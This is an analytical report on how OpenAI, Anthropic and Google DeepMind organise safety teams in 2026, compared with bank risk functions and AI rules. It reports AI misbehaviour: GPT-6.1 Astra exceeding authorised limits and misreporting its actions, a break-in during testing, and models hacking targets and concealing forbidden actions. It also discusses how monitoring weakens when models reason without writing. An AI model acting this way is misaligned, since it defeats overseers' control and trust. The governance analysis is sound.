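Safety work seems to have had more influence after the reorganisation. On 1 September OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its most powerful cyber tools, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. At the end of the month it dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (Geo News, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests of whether the model stayed within authorised limits and accurately reported its actions. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on both, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive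 Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

A cancelled launch is rare public evidence that a risk finding changed a decision. It is weaker evidence about Preparedness in particular, because honesty about completed work and respect for limits don't obviously belong to any of the framework's three categories, and other safety staff may have run those tests. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful that autumn. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have harmed it more than a late product.

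The specialists were presumably also still using tests that Preparedness had built. A company can rely on inherited tests for a while, but they become outdated as models improve. If nobody is responsible for replacing them, the company's testing will gradually get worse, much as the sportswear retailer Mabodia gradually lost its foresight.

### The argument over embedding

Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly argued in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* that more capable technology needed more robust safeguards and closer ties between research, safety and security.

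Earlier access makes more fixes possible. A tester who first sees a model shortly before launch can ask for a delay or a filter, while one who works beside the researchers can also ask them to change the training data or the rewards. This matters for problems like those with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a filter probably can't make a model describe its own actions honestly, and researchers would have to fix that in training.

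Embedding specialists in research also puts them in a better position to question an experiment before it starts, an advantage that applies mainly to AI developers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to release a model. Most of Preparedness's formal power was over releases, and still having a head in July didn't prevent the break-in.

The main objection to the merger is that no separate executive argues for safety. If different executives run research and safety, they have to take a serious disagreement to someone above them both. If Glaese runs both, she can settle it herself, and the chief executive and the board may never hear that anyone objected. She may settle it well, but she is also responsible for the research that a delay would hold up, so she has to weigh her own goals against each other.

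The specialists also have conflicting loyalties because they share deadlines and managers with the people whose models they assess. OpenAI's reply to TNW partly addresses the complaint that nobody sees all the risks together, since the three leaders report to Jain. But it does not address the complaint about independence, because Jain's organisation reports to Glaese.

Whether to embed specialists or keep them in a separate team depends on how many problems they notice and how often managers act on their warnings. Suppose embedded specialists notice 90% of serious problems and a separate team notices 70%. If managers act on 85% of the separate team's warnings, they deal with about 60% of the problems (0.70 × 0.85). Embedding would then be better only if managers acted on more than about two-thirds of the embedded specialists' warnings, because 0.90 × 0.66 is also about 60%.

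Managers' willingness to act probably depends on how disruptive the fix is. A researcher may readily change a model's training reward when a colleague at the next desk suggests it. Missing a launch date is much more disruptive, and a separate reporting line should help most when a warning would require a delay. Embedding safety staff in research teams could therefore lead OpenAI to fix more problems overall but fewer of those that require major disruption. A simple count of fixes would then make the merger look like a success even if the company had become worse at stopping dangerous launches.

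OpenAI could use its own records to check whether embedding safety specialists in research has worked. The records should show when specialists first got access to each model, how often they asked for a delay, who refused, and whether the refusal reached the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Embedding has worked if specialists have had earlier access since July 2026 and their requests for delay succeed as often as before. If they have almost stopped asking for delays while outsiders keep finding serious problems after launch, they have probably lost their influence.

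Outsiders have less evidence. TNW suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers the problem. The August pause meets that standard, but it followed an embarrassing break-in, when restraint also suited the company. An ambiguous test result just before a competitor's launch would be a harder case.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

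OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called these a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

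The three fired researchers denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology publication, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra.

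*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) shows that their individual accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

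Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be accurate. If he gave METR something that company rules didn't allow him to share, the offence would involve both METR and sensitive information. Wang's account is harder to reconcile with the original report, because reading an executive's email is different from sharing secrets with an outside organisation. OpenAI may have had three different reasons and described them in one statement.

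Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he said it was crucial what kind of information they had allegedly mishandled. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), by the Chinese technology site ifanr, quotes his comment.

OpenAI may have good legal or privacy reasons for withholding details. But even if every dismissal was justified, the remaining staff can't tell exactly what their former colleagues did wrong, and people who aren't sure what they may tell an outside assessor will probably say less. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI announced an agreement for METR to work inside the company.

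OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rules on what staff may share with assessors. A comparison with other employees would best settle the dispute. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it had fired product staff for similar breaches, and the researchers' account would be more convincing if it had usually left such breaches unpunished.

### David Robinson's resignation

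David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, published two days after the first report of the dismissals. TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety team's work on transparency. According to ifanr, he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He therefore knew the company's rules unusually well, and he thought the problem extended beyond them.

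He criticized OpenAI for working by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as AI becomes more capable. He praised his colleagues but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster.

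Safeguards help most when they fail independently. If a dangerous action gets past each of three independent safeguards one time in ten, it gets past all three only one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same monitoring software, or on managers facing the same deadline, one fault can disable them together, and the rate may be closer to one in ten. By this reasoning, a company that embeds its safety staff in its research organisation also needs a check that doesn't depend on that organisation.

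OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had announced only days before the essay appeared, is some evidence against Robinson's picture of a company sprinting between launches. It also partly fits his criticism, because OpenAI found the problems only after planning a launch for the following month. Some online commenters objected that people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own. Wealth makes it easier to resign and speak out, but it doesn't affect whether Robinson was right.

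The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than AI researchers understand what a new model will be able to do. Researchers often find out only by training and testing the model, as OpenAI did with Astra, so some trial and error is unavoidable. Companies can still make sure that a failed experiment harms nobody outside the company. OpenAI's promise of more secure testing addresses that risk better than it addresses Robinson's complaint about speed.

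## Safety and policy teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept the kinds of teams that OpenAI has repeatedly closed. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023.

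### Anthropic's teams

| Team | What it does | Where it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Trains Claude to be honest and harmless, and tests models for unexpected behaviour | No public reporting line |
| Interpretability | Studies what happens inside a model | No public reporting line |
| Frontier Red Team | Tests what models can do in areas such as hacking | Jack Clark, through the Anthropic Institute |
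| Societal Impacts | Studies how AI affects people | Jack Clark, through the Anthropic Institute |
| Economics | Studies how AI affects work and the economy | Jack Clark, through the Anthropic Institute |

Unlike OpenAI's Superalignment team, Anthropic's Alignment team does work that the company needs for its current products. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the team also designs Claude's persona, which is part of the product. Anthropic couldn't close the team without reassigning that work.

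Anthropic's Frontier Red Team writes largely for outsiders. *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's job as producing evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. The company's Societal Impacts team has readers both inside and outside Anthropic. In March 2026 the team published a study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, and Anthropic states in *Societal Impacts* that it uses the team's findings to create new tests and change Claude's behaviour. Outsiders would need a list of those changes to judge the team's influence.

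### How a risk finding gets force

Findings about catastrophic risk can oblige Anthropic to act under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. The original policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't prepare adequate safeguards in time.

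The clearest public case of a finding changing a release came in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic hadn't shown that the model could do this, but as a precaution it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model and block dangerous material. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards, so general caution at launch can't explain the stricter ones for Opus 4.

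However, the safeguards had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it lasted eleven months, until April 2026. The finding had changed the launch, but Anthropic had not fully met the conditions that came with it.

Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report, a document the policy now requires every three to six months. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing things that it didn't have to, some of them alarming.

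### The scaling officer and the Trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and receives reports from staff who think the company is breaking it. Staff can report anonymously and can go to someone other than the officer.

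Having a named officer is unusual, judging by the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. But Anthropic's officer isn't necessarily independent. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had the standing to stop a launch, which the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team lacked, but he also helped lead the research that a delay would hold up.

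The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be a check on Anthropic from outside its management. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares and can appoint members of the company's board. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers.

The Trust's power over launches is strongest when Anthropic wants to proceed with a risky model mainly because other companies' models already create much of the same risk. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report. There seems to be no public record of the Trust refusing an approval or demanding a review. The board must consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself but doesn't need its consent.

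### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This commitment didn't depend on what competitors did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with two lists, one of what it would do on its own and one of what it thought the whole industry should do.

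One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that American politics had turned towards competition and growth. It thought that no company could meet the highest safety levels alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

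These points justify rewriting the thresholds and the list of safeguards. They are weaker reasons for dropping the pause, because the pause was meant for situations where Anthropic couldn't meet its own standard. Competition is a better reason for dropping it. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. But this argument is hard to rely on because every company can believe it is the careful one.

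Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal had attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he thought left a lot out but wasn't wrong.

The new policy still contains promises about delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

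| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in highly capable AI | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| All competitors with highly capable AI can make that argument | Delay as needed until its safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

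None of these includes a promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. OpenAI's framework has included a similar exception since April 2025.

Instead of the pause, Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it grades itself on. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This suggests that the safeguards team has enough people and computing power to do difficult work. It doesn't show that the team could delay a launch, because missing a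 goal doesn't trigger a delay.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned about two weeks before the policy revision. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example from the company. He also wrote about crises other than AI and about his interest in poetry. The letter doesn't mention the policy, and the timing alone doesn't establish a connection with his departure. His complaint is evidence that one team leader felt pressure, but it doesn't show whether that pressure changed a decision.

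### A factor of two

Another argument for the revision is that milder consequences for crossing a threshold should make it easier for staff to be honest. If crossing one would force a company to stop, they have a strong incentive to conclude that a model is just below it. The August 2026 risk report was an early test of this argument, because it required a judgment on whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research.

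The policy treats such acceleration as a threshold because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic has crossed it if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together would normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the threshold is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

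The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

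The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty that readers most needed to know about. If the estimate had a standard error of only 0.1, it would by itself leave about a 38% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance but not eliminate it.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by that date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

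The distinction between just under two and just over two matters because either figure implies an enormous change in how people work. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and good ideas get harder to find. Cotra (2026) therefore estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress might require speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

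In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's findings may have prompted the change, but the order of events alone doesn't establish that.

Crossing the threshold means Anthropic must now get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. It doesn't have to delay anything unless one of the conditions about competitors also applies. The August report had therefore leaned towards reassurance even though the truth would have had fairly mild consequences for the company. That counts against the idea that milder consequences are enough to make a company candid in public. Still, the private version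 was franker, and Anthropic let METR read it.

The same executives also play a large part in setting the threshold and judging whether the company has reached it. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Anthropic revised the acceleration threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covered. The July version clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The change is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, and Anthropic published it, but a risk team has less influence when the executives it is trying to persuade can change what it has to prove.

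METR (2026) had already criticised the evidence in May, when it reviewed the February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the report had not shown this. The argument relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said that without other evidence it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

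Outside review also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but readers can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of the August report's section on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had removed nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions. Some METR staff have since begun working inside Anthropic.

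### Interpretability on an 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team used to have the long-term goal of understanding neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts that people could interpret and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

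The team had good technical reasons to adapt. Safety staff often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other systems have also hacked real targets and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but tools that translate its internal activity into text have improved. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

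Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that Anthropic's work on whether Claude knew it was being tested had influenced his thinking, so the two teams didn't reach their conclusions independently. Both also work for companies racing to release models, so their agreement could reflect shared pressure as well as shared evidence.

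The change arguably also shortened the interpretability team's horizon. The old programme might have produced knowledge that nobody needed until models were much more capable, and product teams have no reason to take over that work. A team that supports live monitoring and investigates incidents will probably choose its next task in response to the latest incident. Repenning and Sterman observed this pattern in factories when urgent repairs took time from maintenance. The interpretability team may gain influence but do less foresight.

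The shorter planning horizon may matter less than it seems, though. If AI is now advancing twice as fast, a team that plans 18 months ahead could be preparing for about as much change in models as it did when it planned three years ahead. The team also still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

How the team divides its time would help show which interpretation is right. The team has adapted if it keeps a fixed share of its time for basic questions even during a bad month of incidents. If that share shrinks whenever something goes wrong and doesn't recover, the long-term work is decaying even though the unit itself is safe.

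### Google DeepMind's councils and moves

Google DeepMind has separated technical safety research from responsibility work, which covers ethics reviews and governance. Its main long-term safety team tests models for dangerous abilities and studies how to control more powerful ones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor in 2024. He also led the AGI Safety Council, which considers extreme risks from future AI. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviewed projects against Google's AI principles.

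The councils have senior members but usually deliberate in private. There is no public count of the projects they have changed or rejected, and a case as clear as that of Claude Opus 4 is hard to find.

In April 2024 Google transferred responsible-AI teams from Google Research, the former home of its Ethical AI team, into DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. The move to global affairs that it planned in September 2026 would take responsibility staff further from the engineers again. The technical safety team seems to have been less affected by these changes, perhaps because engineers need its tests and a founder supports it.

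A promise to publish safety reports can have little effect on a launch. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing a brief safety report. Google called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model. If so, the testing function was working, but outsiders couldn't examine the results while people were already using the model. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking an international safety commitment.

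The councils also depend on AI principles that Google, the parent company, can rewrite without giving them a say. In February 2025 Google removed the principles' pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London wanted to join a union, partly because of this change.

### Why these teams have lasted

Founders' support probably best explains why the technical teams survived. At Anthropic, founders have served as chief executive, responsible scaling officer and head of the Institute. At DeepMind, Demis Hassabis still runs the company and Legg has sponsored safety work. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had a founder, Ilya Sutskever, as its sponsor, but a founder can protect a team only while he has power, and Sutskever lost his position in the company.

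Founders' beliefs can also justify moving fast. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier pushes its rivals to behave better. It gives him reason to fund safety teams but also to keep up with competitors, so it supports both the original policy and its revision.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an October 2026 exchange about which side was winning. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed signs that Anthropic had drifted, including $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the weaker policy. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a misconfiguration, which the company later partly retracted. Amodei conceded some mistakes but defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He listed actions that had cost Anthropic money, such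 as delaying its Mythos model, supporting California's AI safety law, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

Those sacrifices make it hard to argue that the teams exist only for the brand. The brand is still valuable, because customers, recruits and regulators all have reasons to prefer a company that looks careful, and a sacrifice can benefit the company later. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had made real sacrifices but thought other considerations had forced some of them. The brand probably gives Anthropic a reason to keep the teams visible even when their advice is unwelcome, and decoupling would look the same from outside.

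Formal rules better explain why the work continues than why the teams survive. Anthropic has to produce a risk report every few months, so somebody has to assess the models regardless of who leads the team. But the rules did not stop the company from giving up its promise to pause. DeepMind's technical safety work began well before the company adopted a safety framework in 2024, so a team can last for years without one.

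The most important factor at Anthropic is the company's age. It is five years old, about a year older than the median corporate venture unit is when it closes, and has grown quickly throughout. None of its teams has faced a long fall in revenue or a new chief executive. DeepMind has had safety researchers for about a decade, including through its merger with Google Brain, but it has a very rich parent company. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its teams may soon have to justify a costly delay to shareholders who don't share the founders' beliefs.

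## Teams that outsiders require: bank risk officers and AI rules

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set up their safety teams voluntarily and can close them when they like. A large bank isn't free to close its risk team, because regulators expect it to employ staff who measure the risks its traders and lenders take and who don't report to them.

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the rules for banks' risk teams have become quite specific. Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank's risk function must have "sufficient authority, stature, resources" and access to the board. Managers can't remove the head of risk unless the directors who supervise them agree. Since 2015, the US Federal Reserve has required the largest banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

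A bank's risk department therefore doesn't have to justify its existence every year by pointing to losses that never happened, but executives may still ignore its advice.

### The risk officer's rank and pay

Before the crisis, the standing of risk officers varied widely among American banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the Journal of Finance in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli combined six facts about each bank into a Risk Management Index.

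| Item | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Post | The bank has a chief risk officer responsible for risk across the company |
| Rank | The risk officer is an executive officer |
| Pay | The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives |
| Relative pay | The risk officer earns a larger fraction of the chief executive's pay |
| Board experience | An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking |
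| Board activity | The committee meets more often than those at similar banks |

Pay is a rough guide to how much weight the risk officer's objections carry, which outsiders can't observe. If the risk officer earns $2 million and the chief executive earns $10 million, the ratio is 0.2. The index combines the six items through principal component analysis, a statistical method that picks out what several measures have in common. A bank therefore scores high if it does well on most of the items, and readers can't tell from the index which one matters.

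The first version, by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of American banks) from 2000 to 2008. The later version extended the period to 1995–2010.

Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower *tail risk*, meaning their share prices fell less on average on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. Over the longer period, a higher index in one year was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next, which suggests that strong risk officers did not make their banks safer by making them unprofitable.

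It is much harder to tell whether the risk officers caused any of this. A cautious board might pay its risk officer well and also avoid dubious mortgages, in which case the bank would have been safe even if the risk officer had done nothing. Causation could also run the other way, since a bank that has just lost money may strengthen its controls. Banks that plan to take large risks also have a reason to hire strong risk staff, which would make their benefit look smaller than it was.

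Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by controlling for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as a decades-old conservative culture. They still found the link, including in a further test that allowed for past risk affecting present controls.

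None of this rules out a separate change that affects both the risk function's standing and the bank's safety. If a bank hires a more careful chief executive, who promotes the risk officer and sells risky assets in the same year, the method will count the sales as an effect of the promotion. The study is good evidence that banks were safer when their risk function had higher standing, and moderate evidence that this standing contributed to their safety.

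The result is also difficult to use in defense of a legal requirement. Regulators already expected these banks to manage their risks, but each bank chose its risk officer's rank and pay. A bank that promotes its risk officer only because a regulator insists may not get the same benefit, because its executives haven't changed their minds about risk.

### Why one bank's managers used their risk staff

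In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. This kind of study can show what happens after a risk officer sends somebody a report, which an index built from company filings can't. Earlier research had mostly explained specialists' influence by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. Hall and his colleagues added *toolmaking*, their term for how risk staff adopt, use and rework tools such as reports, models and planning exercises.

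They describe a bank as having an internal market for information, in which specialists compete for managers' attention. A risk department required by law can still get little of that attention, because finance, strategy and sales staff also bring managers figures and advice.

The three researchers also wrote about the banks in Harvard Business Review in 2013, calling them Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was hardly visible outside its own areas of expertise.

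The difference was partly in what the groups did with their tools. Saxon's risk staff looked for new uses for their expertise and built it into tools that others could use. They also drew on business managers' knowledge and helped them in person to understand the results. Anglo's staff were good at only some of these things.

A manager can do more with a risk model if she understands its result and helped choose its tests. Suppose she is considering a loan to a property developer, and the risk department's model gives a 4% chance of default. If she doesn't know where the 4% comes from, she can only accept or ignore it. If the model shows that the developer would default if rents fell by a tenth, and she helped choose that test, she can ask for more security or lend less. She will probably also consult the risk department about the next loan. The engineers who asked ethics staff what score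 they had to reach on a fairness toolkit had a similar complaint.

A mandate may weaken the incentive to build such a tool. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes asks whether chief risk officers are compliance champions or business partners, and notes that Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, gave risk departments more to do. Risk staff who produce figures for a regulator have secure jobs and plenty of work even if no lender reads the figures.

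A tool that managers find useful may be one that rarely gives them a reason to stop. Shell's scenario planners faced the same danger once they began to interview executives. Hall and colleagues studied how risk staff won attention, but a popular risk group could still have given bad advice. Two banks are also too few to separate the effects of the tools from those of their builders' personalities.

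The two studies can be combined despite their different methods. A regulator could have required both Saxon and Anglo to keep a risk department and set the rank and pay that Ellul and Yerramilli measured, but it could hardly have required Anglo's managers to find their risk department useful.

### What AI developers have to do

Three sets of rules affect how AI developers organise risk work, and only one binds companies that haven't agreed to it.

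The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

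The code comes closest to the rules for banks. Signatories commit to "allocating appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, and the resources include staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get computing power, although the code might not have covered its research on future models.

Signatories also have to keep some jobs apart. The head of research or of products can be responsible for managing a risk, but a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor that work and must not also run research or product development. On paper, that would rule out giving the monitoring job to Mia Glaese, who leads both research and safety at OpenAI, or to Jared Kaplan, if he is both Anthropic's scaling officer and a leader of its research. Either company could comply by giving that job to somebody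 else.

The code still protects risk teams only loosely. It sets no minimum budget or number of staff, and a company decides for itself, at least at first, what is "appropriate". It also assigns duties to people rather than to a named team, so a company could break up its risk team, give each risk to a different manager and still comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

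That wording doesn't require a team, let alone an independent one. A company could comply by describing a committee that meets once a quarter. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than two years of the salary OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness.

SB 53 does more for individuals. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious accidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, and must tell their directors what staff have reported. These protections don't cover an employee who takes the same concern to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, so they don't solve the problem that OpenAI's three dismissals in October created for its remaining staff.

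The third set of rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

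Of the three sets of rules, only the second layer specifically calls for a team. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), companies must "empower an internal team" to make sure controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that somebody fixes any problems.

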